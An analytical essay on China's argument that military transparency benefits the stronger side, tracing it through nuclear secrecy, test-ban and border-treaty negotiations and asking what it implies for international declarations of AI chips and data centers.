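# China's argument that transparency favors the stronger side, and what it means for declarations of AI computing power

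## The argument and the question it raises for compute

Chinese officials, military officers and scholars have long argued that military transparency helps the stronger country and exposes the weaker one. Transparency here means giving other states information about one's forces, facilities or plans, by choice or because a treaty requires it. Opacity means deliberately withholding that information. A common Western view is that transparency helps everyone, because states that know what their rivals hold are less likely to misjudge them.

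China developed this argument about missiles and warheads. It matters for artificial intelligence because several proposals for international AI rules start by asking states to report how many AI chips they have and where they are, and China has fewer chips than the United States. If China applies the same reasoning to chips, these proposals could fail at the first step.

The United States has already begun asking China for more openness about AI in general terms. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met China's vice premier in New York and called for a move "from opaque to more transparency" between the world's top two AI powers, as Sedensky (2026) reported in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*. The United States proposed only a channel for notifying the other side of AI incidents that could affect national security, not an inventory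 of chips. Later that week, the two governments agreed to a dialogue that the White House said would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Two months earlier, former US officials had recommended AI safety talks, arguing that these would give Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities, as Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. Chinese officials who already suspected that transparency is a way of finding weak points could have cited that argument as evidence.

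### The argument in three steps

A commentary in Beijing Review, a state-run English-language magazine, contains one of the clearest short versions of the argument. Its author was a research fellow at the China Institute of International Studies, a foreign-policy institute in Beijing.

1. A strong state that shows its forces deters others. Rivals see what they would face and hold back.
2. A weak state that shows its forces reveals what an enemy would have to attack, or outbuild.
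3. Equal disclosure therefore has unequal effects, and a strong state that asks for it is asking for an advantage.

To illustrate the second and third steps, suppose an attacker can destroy nine out of ten missiles whose locations it knows. A state with 1,000 missiles that publishes every location still has about 100 after the attack, enough to retaliate. A state with 20 missiles that makes the same disclosure has about two left and can no longer retaliate. If it instead keeps 15 of its 20 missiles hidden, it can expect to have 15 or 16 left.

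Writers on China sometimes call this a "doctrine", but the word is shorthand for a recurring argument that no single official text sets out. China's report to the 2010 review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty endorsed "undiminished security for all" and asked that each country adopt transparency measures voluntarily, according to its own situation (reproduced in Li and Zhao 2016, *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking*). The blunter claim that transparency favors the stronger side appears in interviews, newspaper articles and scholarly work. Kardon (2010), in *China's Emerging Debate on Military Transparency*, found it in the remarks of several officers and officials. The political scientist Oriana Skylar Mastro reviewed more than 100 authoritative Chinese sources and named the pattern the "vulnerability hypothesis", which holds that rising powers are likely to reject military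 transparency because it leaves them exposed.

Mastro's four threads of Chinese thinking separate two premises that the short version of the argument combines. Two threads concern capability: that transparency gives the opponent operational advantages, and that only the strong can use it to deter. The other two concern danger: that the United States is inherently threatening because it is a declining power, and that openness raises the risk of war while one power is overtaking another. So the argument requires both a weaker state and a stronger one that might act on what it learns. If the stronger state is not hostile, disclosure does little harm, however large the gap in strength.

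Kardon added that if weakness justifies secrecy, growing strength should justify more openness. In 2010 he thought he saw the beginnings of that shift in China, though much of the new openness consisted of parades and scripted exercises. Kardon's implication makes the argument testable, because a government that used it only as an excuse would have no reason to open up as it grew stronger.

### What a state can be open about

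Chinese writers rarely reject transparency outright. They distinguish between transparency of intentions (policy, such as when a weapon would be used) and transparency of capabilities (numbers, types, locations and readiness). China has pledged since its first nuclear test in 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first. The Beijing Review commentary argued that, given this pledge, the number of Chinese bombs and their deployment matter little.

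This argument has some merit. Wu Riqiang, a former missile designer who wrote the chapter on transparency in Li and Zhao's volume, pointed out that Americans worry about North Korean nuclear weapons but not British ones. The difference is in their relationship with each country. But the usual Western reply, which Wu also reported, seems at least as strong. Armed forces take years to change, while a policy can change quickly and may have been deceptive from the start.

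A declaration is a formal report, by a state or a company, of what it holds or does. Verification is how others check that the report is true and complete. Inspectors can count the missiles in a shed and compare the total with the declared figure, but they have no comparable way to check a promise about what a leader would do in a crisis. An agreement that depends on verification will therefore tend to require facts about capabilities, which is the kind of openness that China argues is dangerous.

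A declaration can be accurate but incomplete if, for example, a country correctly describes ten sites and leaves out an eleventh. To catch the omission, the other side has to search outside the declared list, usually with its own satellites, sensors and other intelligence tools, which arms controllers call national technical means. The more the other side can already see with these tools, the less a declaration reveals to it.

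### What compute is, and why it can be counted

Compute is the computing power that trains and runs AI systems. Most of it comes from specialized chips in data centers. AI also depends on electricity, data, algorithms and skilled people, but these are harder to account for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that electricity has many other uses and that stored data and algorithms take up very little physical space. Chips are easier to account for because they are physical objects and large AI projects need thousands of them.

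Few companies can make AI chips, and *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes the bottlenecks in their production. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that AI chips require. Three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory that goes into them, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. Someone who watches those firms can follow new chips from the factory onward.

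Large data centers are also easy to spot. Satellites reliably detect those that draw more than about 10 megawatts, mostly by their cooling equipment. That corresponds to roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, a unit that counts different chips by their performance relative to Nvidia's H100. Detection becomes doubtful below that size, and Koopmanschap and Barten think the search for hidden capacity would be the first part of any agreement to fail as facilities shrink.

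Outsiders can tell who owns most of the world's frontier AI chips much more easily than they can tell where the chips are, which matters for declarations. The research group Epoch AI, whose figures Koopmanschap and Barten use, counted 20.2 million of these chips worldwide. It traced 15.7 million to the company that owns them and attributed another 1.12 million to China. But the facilities it had identified housed only 15% of the world total. Epoch was looking only for large sites, and intelligence agencies surely know more.

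A compute declaration would fill in that picture. It is a report of the AI chips or data centers that a state or company owns, where they are, or what they are used for. Baker and colleagues divide the contents into two parts:

- **Ownership:** which large clusters of chips an organization has. A registry of individual chips is one possible form.
- **Use:** what those clusters have been doing. This part could include training data, code and model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI system, and Baker and colleagues would send it only through technology that lets a checker confirm compliance without seeing the secrets.

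Proposals differ on who would receive the report and what would happen next. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends, as an early step, that large compute providers report the location of their data centers to their own country's regulators. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes much further. Countries would move the vast majority of their AI chips into declared facilities, where inspectors could confirm that the chips are present and what they are doing. The Chinese argument applies in full to this international proposal, but it has little force against domestic reporting, because the information need not leave the country and a rival would learn nothing from it.

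### Why the nuclear argument might carry over

Both premises seem to hold for compute. China is the weaker party, by most accounts, and the United States is already acting against it through export controls, the US and allied rules that restrict sales to China of advanced AI chips, chipmaking tools and related services. These controls are not a complete ban. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to Chinese customers, a decision that AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026) discusses. But the controls give the United States a way to exploit what it learns without attacking anything.

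At the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai, practitioners said that frontier training in China still relied largely on foreign chips reached through offshore partners, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. An honest declaration of compute use would name those partners, and American officials could then try to close the route. The total amount of compute could be sensitive too. The AI Frontiers commentary recommends changing the aim of export rules from keeping China's chips a generation behind to keeping America's total compute ahead. Officials running such a policy would need a good estimate of China's total, and a declaration would provide one.

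Baker and colleagues rate ownership declarations as less sensitive than usage declarations, because a list of data centers is of less direct use to a competitor than a set of model weights. They acknowledge that an adversary could use the list to choose military targets, but answer that a similar risk did not stop the United States and the Soviet Union from telling each other where their nuclear bases were. That precedent is a weak reply to China, because the two superpowers had large and roughly equal arsenals, so neither was in the weaker position that the Chinese argument describes. Numbers and locations are also what Chinese writers on nuclear weapons most want to keep secret, so Beijing may find it hard to accept the ownership declarations that Western authors consider easy.

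The analogy is limited because a small nuclear force can survive by hiding some of its missiles, whereas a large data center is hard to hide. The superintelligence agreement assumes that intelligence agencies already know where the big ones are. Where that is true, China reveals little by declaring their locations. The argument's first step is also doubtful, since it is far from obvious that a display of American computing power deters anyone, and it might just as easily prompt China to build faster.

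### Refusal or a price

Suppose the argument does carry over. Two different predictions follow, and they call for different proposals.

One possibility is that China would refuse to declare its computing power. It would treat any request for chip numbers as intelligence-gathering, because it is behind and its rival restricts its supply of chips. A drafter who believed this would drop international declarations or design an agreement that relied on what each side can see for itself.

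The other prediction is that China would trade openness for concessions. If openness hurts the weaker side, that side can ask for something in return, which might be access to chips, limits on the American side, or relief from a threat. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026), writing with Simon Goldstein, argues that China will not accept a deal to slow AI development that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal. They are writing about the pace of development, not declarations, but they treat China's consent as dependent on the terms. Bessent has sounded less hopeful, at least about stopping altogether. The Center for American Progress quotes him as saying in September 2026 that "the Chinese won't pause".

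Chinese statements can support either reading. In 2020 Fu Cong, then head of arms control at the foreign ministry, said that hostile American policies obliged China to keep some ambiguity about its nuclear arsenal. He also said that China would join arms limitation talks if the United States committed to cutting its own arsenal to a level similar to China's, as Lo reported in the South China Morning Post. This was a conditional offer, but the condition was so demanding that in practice it may have amounted to a refusal. Observers can distinguish a conditional offer from a refusal by seeing whether China's conduct changes when the terms do.

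It therefore helps to judge a proposal for compute declarations in a set order. The first question is whether China has in fact refused inspections that would expose a weakness and accepted others, and whether its secrecy eased as its arsenal grew. If China's missile decisions never followed the argument, it is a poor guide to what the country will do about chips. The second question is how the two sides compare in compute, because the argument applies only if one side is weaker. The third is what each line of the declaration would reveal, since some would reveal much more than others. Estimating what China might ask for in return requires answers to all three. Beijing's current statements about AI are best considered last, when they can be compared with those answers.

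## How secrecy protects a small nuclear force

China distrusted arms control before it had nuclear weapons. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing them in the atmosphere, in space and under water. All three had already tested many times and could continue underground, while China was a year away from its first test, which it carried out above ground. In July 1963 the Communist Party's newspaper, the People's Daily, ran an editorial headed "Exposing the Nuclear Fraud of the United States", which Fan Jishe cites in his chapter of Li and Zhao's volume. After its own test in 1964, the Chinese government called the treaty a "big fraud" intended to preserve the three countries' monopoly, as Rust (2025) recounts in *Could China's New Nuclear Weapons Signal a New Era of Arms Control?*

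That complaint was about unequal limits, but China came to view openness with the same suspicion. In a recent article summarized by Rust, the former missile designer Wu Riqiang argues that China continued to see arms control as a way to trick or restrict it, and so put maximum secrecy and the survival of its weapons ahead of reassuring other countries. China had reason to worry because the United States had threatened it with nuclear weapons in the 1950s, during the Korean War and the Taiwan Strait crisis, and China's own arsenal stayed small for decades. Fravel and Medeiros (2010), in *China's Search for Assured Retaliation*, call the vulnerability that China accepted in those years "striking".

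Wu's chapter in Li and Zhao traces China's official position on openness to a 1991 working paper for the UN Disarmament Commission, in which China held that transparency should not compromise any state's security. In 1993, the Chinese delegate Peng Qingyuan told a conference of parliamentarians in New Delhi that countries with the largest and most advanced arsenals had an obligation to disclose first.

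### Three versions of the argument

Li Bin, a physicist and arms-control scholar at Tsinghua University, writes in *Chinese Thinking On Nuclear Weapons* (2015) that, in the traditional Chinese view, a small nuclear force needs more secrecy to protect it. He also describes a widespread belief in China that falling behind in technology invites attack, and traces it to the First Opium War, when Western powers invaded. People who hold this belief see a technological gap as dangerous even when no particular enemy threatens them, and they could apply the belief to chips as well as missiles.

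The 2012 Beijing Review commentary on strong and weak states illustrated its case with a story from the classic novel *Romance of the Three Kingdoms*. Zhuge Liang, a commander facing a much stronger army, defeats it by convincing the enemy that his empty fortress is full of traps and ambushes. Li wants secrecy to protect real missiles, which are safe if well hidden, even when the enemy knows they exist. Zhuge Liang is instead hiding the absence of soldiers, so his trick fails if the enemy guesses correctly.

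The official version comes from Fu Cong's 2020 interview, in which he blamed American hostility for China's ambiguity. According to the transcript published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Director-General FU Cong's Interview with Kommersant* (2020), he called China the most transparent of the nuclear-weapon states on doctrine, because its no-first-use pledge has no conditions. On numbers, he said that an "extremely limited" force needed some ambiguity to deter anyone. He then listed what made this necessary:

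- The United States treated China as its biggest competitor and had about 6,000 warheads.
- It refused to promise no first use.
- It was deploying missile defenses around the world.
- It was talking about putting intermediate-range missiles near China.

Fu said that under these circumstances nobody could expect China to be "both transparent in doctrine and transparent in numbers". His figure for the American arsenal probably includes retired warheads, since Zhao (2018) put the US and Russian arsenals at around 4,000 weapons each. Zhao estimated from open-source research that China had fewer than 300.

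Most of Fu's reasons concern American hostility, and some evidence suggests that hostility matters as much as weakness. Wu reports in Li and Zhao that in the 1980s and 1990s China let American visitors into its nuclear test sites and almost all of its nuclear-weapon research facilities, even though it knew some of them were intelligence officers. The visits stopped after a 1999 US congressional report, the Cox Report, accused China of stealing warhead designs. China's arsenal was small throughout this period, but its relationship with the United States had changed, so weakness alone cannot explain why China first allowed the visits and why they later stopped.

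### Retaliation that an attacker cannot rule out

In *Certainty of Uncertainty*, Wu (2013) explains how secrecy can protect a small force. He lists four ways a country can guarantee retaliation after a surprise attack: build a very large number of weapons, keep at least one very quiet submarine on patrol at all times, hold missiles in silos ready to launch on warning, or keep mobile missiles constantly moving at random. According to Wu, China did none of these, and its mobile missiles normally sat in garrisons or underground, where a surprise attack might destroy or trap them.

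China relied instead on what Wu and others call first-strike uncertainty, the chance that an attacker will fail to destroy every weapon and suffer retaliation. This uncertainty arises mainly because the attacker may not know exactly how many weapons there are or where they are. Hiding them can work even against an attacker that controls the sky. During the 1991 Gulf War, the US-led coalition made 1,460 strikes against Iraq's Scud missiles, but Wu notes that there is no evidence that any destroyed a mobile launcher.

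An attacker has to be almost certain of success. Wu cites McGeorge Bundy, a former US national security adviser, who argued that an attacker is not safe unless it destroys very nearly 100 percent of the enemy's nuclear weapons. But Wu does not think the slightest doubt is enough to deter an attacker, and he gives no exact threshold. He concludes that foreign governments credited China with a retaliatory force once it had missiles that could reach them and could be moved and hidden to some degree. China's own leaders were harder to satisfy, because they also knew whether the troops could launch the missiles without outside help.

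### The arithmetic

In the earlier example, an attacker destroyed nine out of ten missiles it had located. A serious attacker would probably fire a second warhead at each one. If each warhead has a 0.9 chance of destroying its target, independently of the other, then the chance that both fail and the missile survives is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 100. If the attacker has located *n* missiles, an average of 0.01 × *n* survive, and the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

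| Force attacked | Warheads fired | Average survivors | Chance that any survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 missiles, all located | 40 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 20 missiles, 5 of them hidden | 30 | 5.15 | 100% |
| 100 missiles, all located | 200 | 1 | 63% |
| 400 missiles, all located | 800 | 4 | 98% |

A country with 400 missiles could publish a map of them and still be almost certain to have some left to retaliate with after an attack. Attacking all 400 would take 800 warheads, more than half of the 1,550 deployed strategic warheads that New START, the last US-Russian nuclear treaty, allowed each side. A country with 20 missiles that published such a map would have an 82% chance of losing all of them. If it hid five of the 20, it would be certain to be able to retaliate, as long as those five stayed hidden and could still be launched.

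These percentages assume that the two warheads fail independently. If both rely on the same wrong coordinates, the second adds nothing. If every failure were of that kind, each located missile would have a 1 in 10 chance of surviving, and the exposed force of 20 would have an 88% chance of keeping at least one. A real attacker's odds would fall somewhere between these two cases, and the attacker would not know exactly where. The uncertainty that Wu describes therefore includes the attacker's doubts about its own weapons, which China's secrecy does not determine.

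Missile defense helps the attacker. Suppose each surviving missile carries one warhead and the attacker's defenses stop 80% of the warheads. The exposed force of 20 then has about a 4% chance of getting a warhead through, down from 18%. Five hidden missiles would have a 67% chance, down from 100%. This helps explain why Fu brought up missile defense when a journalist asked him about numbers.

### Which facts are worth hiding

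Location is the most important secret, because an attacker cannot aim at a missile it has not found. A silo's coordinates are useful for as long as the silo exists, but those of a mobile launcher may be out of date within the hour.

A country's total number of missiles matters because an attacker who knows it can tell whether it has found them all. Suppose an attacker has found 20 Chinese missiles, has a 99% chance of destroying each one, and thinks there is a 30% chance that five more are hidden. Its risk of retaliation is about 43%. If China declares a total of 20 and the attacker believes it, the risk falls to 18%. Verification increases the danger to the weaker side, because an attacker could dismiss an unverified figure as a bluff. But a believable total of 25 would raise the attacker's estimate of the risk, because it would learn that it had missed five missiles. Publishing a total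 is dangerous mainly when the other side has already found nearly everything, and the country publishing it may not know whether that is the case.

Policy statements cost little by comparison. A promise not to use nuclear weapons first gives an attacker no coordinates and no count.

Wu draws similar lines in his chapter for Li and Zhao. He thinks China would harm itself by disclosing the exact number of its weapons, where it stores and deploys them, the precise range and accuracy of its missiles, or their trajectories and guidance systems. He sees no harm in giving the rough size of the arsenal, which he put at no more than 300 weapons. Revealing the names of missiles under development, or their flight tests, could even help by signaling that China can retaliate.

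The same chapter reports Li Bin's prediction that as China's weapons become harder to destroy, their safety will depend on "geographical ambiguity instead of quantitative ambiguity". China could then eventually publish how many weapons it has while keeping their locations secret. This makes Kardon's test more specific, since growing strength should bring openness about totals before locations.

A state may become less willing to disclose its forces even when they remain hard to find. Wu thought that Britain and France could safely publish their numbers because their submarines were so hard to find. In 2021, however, Britain decided to stop publishing the size of its stockpile and its numbers of deployed warheads and missiles, citing a changing security environment, according to *Truth or Dare* (Oliker, Stärk and colleagues, 2023). Britain's submarines were still hard to find, but it preferred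 more ambiguity, even as a democracy with a small arsenal and strong allies.

### Why a workable deal may not exist

A weaker state acting on its own can choose what to reveal. An arms-control agreement limits that choice, because the other side needs enough information to detect cheating. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) models this problem mathematically.

One state in the model might arm in secret. The other wants to prevent this, and can respond with sanctions, an arms buildup of its own or war. An agreement would save both of them the cost of that contest, and the monitoring state can use some of the savings to reward restraint. The first state will not cheat covertly if

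δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

Here S is the value an agreement saves, λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring detects it. W is what the cheating state can expect from a conflict once it is armed, V is what it gets if the agreement collapses, k is the cost of arming, and δ is the weight both states give to the future. The left side is the reward a cheating state would lose if caught, multiplied by the chance that its cheating is discovered. The right side is the expected gain from cheating. Better detection increases only the left side, so the agreement holds once monitoring reaches a minimum level, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement.

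A state's security limits how much transparency it can accept in an arms control agreement. Inspectors who check for forbidden weapons may also learn where the permitted ones are, how good they are, or how to attack the base. If they learn enough, the monitoring state would gain more by using this information than by keeping the agreement. An agreement with inspections is possible only if inspectors can see enough to detect violations without exceeding that limit.

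In the model, if monitoring revealed nothing of military value, the two states could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat, because they could increase monitoring until cheating was no longer worthwhile. Fear of cheating therefore explains why arms control is rare only if the monitoring state also cannot convincingly promise not to exploit what it sees.

The Chinese argument fits this model well. In the arithmetic above, a complete list of sites gives an attacker an 82% chance of disarming the country with 20 missiles, but only a 2% chance of disarming the one with 400. The country with the smaller force can therefore tolerate much less monitoring. Coe and Vaynman do not limit the problem to small arsenals or to China. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections because it feared they would expose weaknesses in its forces. Iraq obstructed inspectors in the 1990s,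 even after it had suspended its weapons programs, because it believed the United States would use their findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The United States took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons, and invaded in 2003.

Some agreements avoid the problem because they need no inspections. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, whose construction they could track through espionage, but failed to limit armies and air forces. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each superpower could monitor from outside.

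According to Coe and Vaynman, the two requirements conflict more when the restricted item is small, quick to produce or similar to civilian goods, and when other secrets are kept in the same place. The conflict is also worse in a closed political system, where less is already public and an inspector can therefore learn more. Several of these conditions apply to AI chips in China. The same chips can serve commercial and military users, and the buildings that house them also hold valuable software.

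According to New Books Network's summary of Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), the uncertainty created by leadership transitions or social unrest can make arms control possible. If so, a rival that refuses an agreement now may accept one later.

### What rivals conclude from silence

A weaker state may not be able to hide its weakness by keeping quiet. A standard result in economics, usually called unraveling, suggests that other states will infer it from the silence.

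Suppose five countries have 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20 missiles, and all want to look strong. If none reveals its number, outsiders assume each has the average, 60. The countries with 100 and 80 gain by proving that they have more. Outsiders then know that the silent ones average 40, so the country with 60 reveals its number too. The average of the rest falls to 30, and the country with 40 follows. Everyone can then work out that the last country has 20, so its secrecy has achieved nothing.

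The result requires that countries can prove their strength without harming themselves, that outsiders know they can, and that outsiders treat silence as a sign of weakness. The first condition can fail for nuclear weapons, because proving that a missile exists can reveal its location. Strong countries may also have reasons to stay silent. Oliker and colleagues point out that powerful states hide some capabilities so that others will not copy or counter them. The United States declassified its warhead numbers in 2021 but did not release them in 2022, because other nuclear-armed states had not followed its example. It would have had less reason to withhold them if openness simply helped the strong.

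Rivals may also read silence as a sign of strength, which is the logic of the empty fortress. A military planner who is afraid of being caught unprepared will assume that a silent country has a large force, perhaps 100 missiles. A silent country with 20 then looks five times stronger than it is, and it would lose that advantage by telling the truth. This is the reverse of unraveling, because the country that wants to appear harmless now has the strongest reason to disclose.

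Some foreign analysts have taken China's silence about its nuclear force as a sign of weakness, and others as a sign of strength. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that the United States could destroy the force in a first strike, and Wu objected that they had assumed perfect American intelligence. Wu's chapter in Li and Zhao also mentions two very high estimates of China's arsenal, 3,000 warheads from a team at Georgetown University and 1,600 to 1,800 from a Russian author. Wu thinks overestimation can be stabilizing, because both sides should be cautious if each overestimates the other's ability to retaliate while knowing the limits of its own. Oliker and colleagues accept that this can happen, but warn that ambiguity can instead lead rivals to underestimate each other and take more risks.

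### The American objection and the Chinese reply

Wu's reasoning assumes that a frightened rival will hold back, but American critics reply that it may build more weapons instead. If the United States does not know what weapons China has or plans to build, it will prepare for the worst, and China could face a larger American force than if it had been open.

Cheng (2025), in *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture*, found that uncertainty about China's growing arsenal had led some US officials to assume the worst, including that China had abandoned its no-first-use policy and was seeking as many nuclear weapons as the United States. She considers both possible but not the most likely. China's openness about its intentions had not reassured the admiral in charge of US nuclear forces, who said in 2021 that he could drive a truck through the no-first-use policy.

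In Fu's 2020 interview, the interviewer asked about American claims that China might already have 1,000 warheads. Fu cited a Pentagon report that put the number in the low 200s but declined to confirm any figure, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. He relied on an American estimate to rebut the exaggerated claims, although his own government could have settled the matter by disclosing the number.

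Wu, a Chinese scholar, argues in Li and Zhao that outsiders could already estimate from China's production of nuclear material that it had at most a few hundred warheads, so claims that it had thousands were irresponsible. He also argues that transparency can resolve only disputes that arise from misunderstanding. He sees the main problem between China and the United States as China's rise and the relative decline of the United States, which better information would not change. Xu Hui and Han Xiaofeng, two other scholars he cites, suggest that Washington benefits when China refuses to be more transparent, because it can use the refusal to discredit China.

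Many Chinese scholars conclude that trust has to come before transparency. Officials have taken a similar line on nuclear issues in general. Zhao (2024) writes in *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* that they increasingly make clear that they want the two countries to stabilize their political relationship first. Wu acknowledges that this approach prevents any progress while the larger relationship is bad. It is also circular if the relationship is bad partly because neither side knows what the other is building.

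Wu's point about nuclear material was reasonable when he made it, but it depended on China having stopped production. Oliker and colleagues note that the United States, Russia, Britain and France have announced that they no longer make such material for weapons. Their list does not include China, which Wu had urged to make the same announcement. He also recommended that China publish a ceiling of 300 or 500 warheads, which would not help anyone plan an attack.

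The arithmetic supports Wu, because it gives a small nuclear power good reasons to hide where its weapons are, and sometimes exactly how many it has, but no reason to withhold a loose upper limit that might reassure its rivals. Wu blames some of China's remaining secrecy on inertia and a closed political culture. His example is the headquarters of China's missile force, which appeared on no public map even though two US defense secretaries had visited it.

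## Which inspections China has accepted and which it has refused

If some Chinese secrecy is habit, as Wu suggests, a single refusal is weak evidence of strategy. China's treaty record from the early 1990s to about 2016 is better evidence, because a treaty states what each member must report and whom it must let in. China accepted some of these terms and opposed others.

### Three explanations and what each predicts

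According to the weakness explanation, China resists transparency for the reason it gives, which is that transparency favors the stronger side. If so, we would expect China to refuse any report or inspection that would help a stronger, hostile state find or count its forces, and to accept those that would not. We would also expect it to resist most on nuclear weapons and in dealings with the United States.

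The equal-treatment explanation is that China mainly objects to a few states keeping special rights. If this is right, China should accept even intrusive inspections when the same rules bind everyone. It might sometimes ask for more monitoring, as long as everyone shares the results.

The domestic-secrecy explanation is that China refuses inspections because its political system is used to withholding a great deal from its own citizens. If so, it should refuse almost every inspection, even when disclosure would be harmless or the other side is friendly.

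Weakness and a desire for equal treatment are hard to tell apart as explanations for which inspections China accepts, because a weak state usually benefits from equal rules. The most useful cases are those where the two explanations would lead to different decisions, such as an equal rule that would expose a weakness or an unequal rule that favors China.

### The test ban: whose evidence counts

In January 1994 the Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva body that negotiates by consensus, began talks on a treaty to ban all nuclear test explosions. According to *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, a report published by Stanford University, these were the first important negotiations on a multilateral disarmament treaty in which China took part from beginning to end.

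China was clearly behind in testing. Gallagher (2019), in *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability*, counts 46 Chinese tests by 1996, against 1,030 American, 715 Soviet or Russian and 210 French ones. Britain had carried out only 45 but also received American data. China was in the middle of a series of tests it needed to develop smaller warheads, which would fit on mobile missiles and make its retaliatory force harder to destroy. A ban would stop that work and also bring in inspectors, so under the weakness explanation China had strong reasons to refuse.

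The negotiators planned a shared monitoring system of 321 stations that would pick up shock waves, underwater sound and radioactive particles. If something looked like a nuclear explosion, a member could ask for an on-site inspection. The hardest arguments with China were about these inspections, starting with what evidence could justify one.

The United States wanted to allow any kind of information, including its own intelligence. China and Pakistan wanted to exclude all national technical means and rely on the shared system. *Unfinished Business* (Johnson 2009) reports that both countries said they had been victims of false American intelligence. China probably had in mind the *Yinhe*, a Chinese cargo ship that the United States accused in 1993 of carrying chemical-weapons ingredients to Iran, though a search found none.

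China also objected in principle to national technical means, calling them "inherently selective, arbitrary and subjective" because the state that owns a satellite decides where to point it and which pictures to show. Many developing countries agreed, since only a few states had such tools. A country with good satellites could build a case against China, but China could rarely do the same.

China's proposal for satellite monitoring supports the equal-treatment explanation especially well. China wanted the shared system to include internationally funded satellites, along with about 60 ground sensors to detect the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion. The satellites could have watched possible test sites, presumably including China's own. A government that only wanted to hide would not have proposed this, although one could object that the offer was safe because it was bound to fail.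 Only Pakistan supported the satellites. Most delegations thought them too expensive, and Gallagher notes that the United States already had its own.

In June 1996 the chairman, the Dutch diplomat Jaap Ramaker, proposed a compromise. States could use national technical means if they followed "generally recognised principles of international law", a phrase that negotiators took to exclude espionage. He also stated for the record that verification would respect members' sovereignty. China accepted this, although in September 1995 it had insisted that it would never allow evidence from national technical means to trigger an inspection.

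### The test ban: who approves an inspection

China also wanted inspections to be difficult to start. Under what negotiators called a red-light rule, an inspection would go ahead unless the treaty's Executive Council voted to stop it, while a green-light rule would require the council to approve it first. China, Russia and Israel wanted a green-light rule requiring the approval of two-thirds of the council, or 34 of its 51 members.

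Ramaker proposed a simple majority, or 26 votes if everyone took part. China's ambassador, Sha Zukang, said China could not sign on those terms. After checking that Britain, France and Russia would accept three-fifths, Sha offered it and insisted on settling the matter directly with the United States. The final text requires at least 30 votes in favor, halfway between 26 and 34. According to Johnson, this was the only substantive change to Ramaker's June draft.

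The four votes matter because an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. Under the final rule, 22 members can block an inspection by voting no or abstaining. Blocking one would have taken 26 members under a simple majority of the full council, and 18 under China's original proposal. China feared that the United States and its allies would outvote it, and the compromise made that harder.

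China gave up more on timing. It had wanted up to three days of compulsory consultation and up to three weeks of preparation before a first inspection of no more than 15 days. A second inspection, of up to 30 days, would have required another vote. Under the treaty, inspectors are instead supposed to reach the site within a week of a request and can stay for 60 days, which can be extended by up to 70 more. In return, the host can shield sensitive places unrelated to the treaty, and the council can penalize a country that makes a frivolous or abusive request.

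China's demands fit both the weakness and the equal-treatment explanations, but its decision to sign the test ban fits the weakness explanation less well. Gallagher recalls that the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston, using evidence up to the fall of 1995, predicted that China would not commit to a ban in 1996 if the ban constrained the development of its nuclear force. China signed anyway and gave up tests it had planned. According to Gallagher, it did so partly because it judged that it could deter an attack without further testing, and partly because it believed that the United States and Russia were coming to share its view of nuclear weapons. China also wanted to look responsible to countries without nuclear weapons, and it secured a rule that the treaty could not take effect until India and Pakistan had ratified it.

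Other countries also feared spying. Israel, a close American partner, wanted slower and less intrusive inspections because its neighbors might use them to get into its nuclear facility at Dimona. All five recognized nuclear powers opposed compulsory openness about their former test sites. *China's Signature on Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes confidence-building in the final treaty as consisting mainly of voluntary reports on large chemical explosions.

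China agreed to inspections when it signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but nobody can send inspectors under the treaty because it has never entered into force. Neither China nor the United States has ratified it. Progress on the monitoring stations in China was also slow. In 2013, 17 years after China signed, the CTBTO, the organization preparing to run the monitoring system, described tests at the Chinese stations as the first formal step toward certifying them.

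### Opening border garrisons to Russia

While bargaining in Geneva, China was negotiating with its northern and western neighbors about conventional forces. These talks, which began with the Soviet Union in 1989, led to two agreements with Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan, in 1996 and 1997. Both apply within 100 kilometers of the former Soviet border with China, on each side.

*Letter dated 13 May 1996 from the representatives of China, Kazakstan, Kyrgyzstan* (Qin, Arystanbekova and colleagues, 1996) contains the text of the 1996 agreement, which the five governments sent to the United Nations. By December 15 each year, the two sides exchange figures for the troops and main types of weapons they will have in the zone on January 1. They give at least ten days' notice of exercises with more than 25,000 people and invite up to six observers to the largest ones. If one side sees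 something it does not understand, it can demand an explanation within seven days, or two in an emergency, but it can visit the place only if the other side invites it.

The 1997 agreement added ceilings and compulsory inspections. FAS's *Mutual Reduction of Military Forces in the Border Areas* gives a limit of 3,900 tanks for China and 3,900 for the four former Soviet countries together. Each side can carry out a limited number of inspections a year and must accept the same from the other, according to *The ratification of the agreement between the Republic of Kazakhstan*, a text published by the law firm Заң және Құқық. The text exempts two areas, around Khabarovsk and Vladivostok, both in Russia, so China accepted less protection than the other side on this point.

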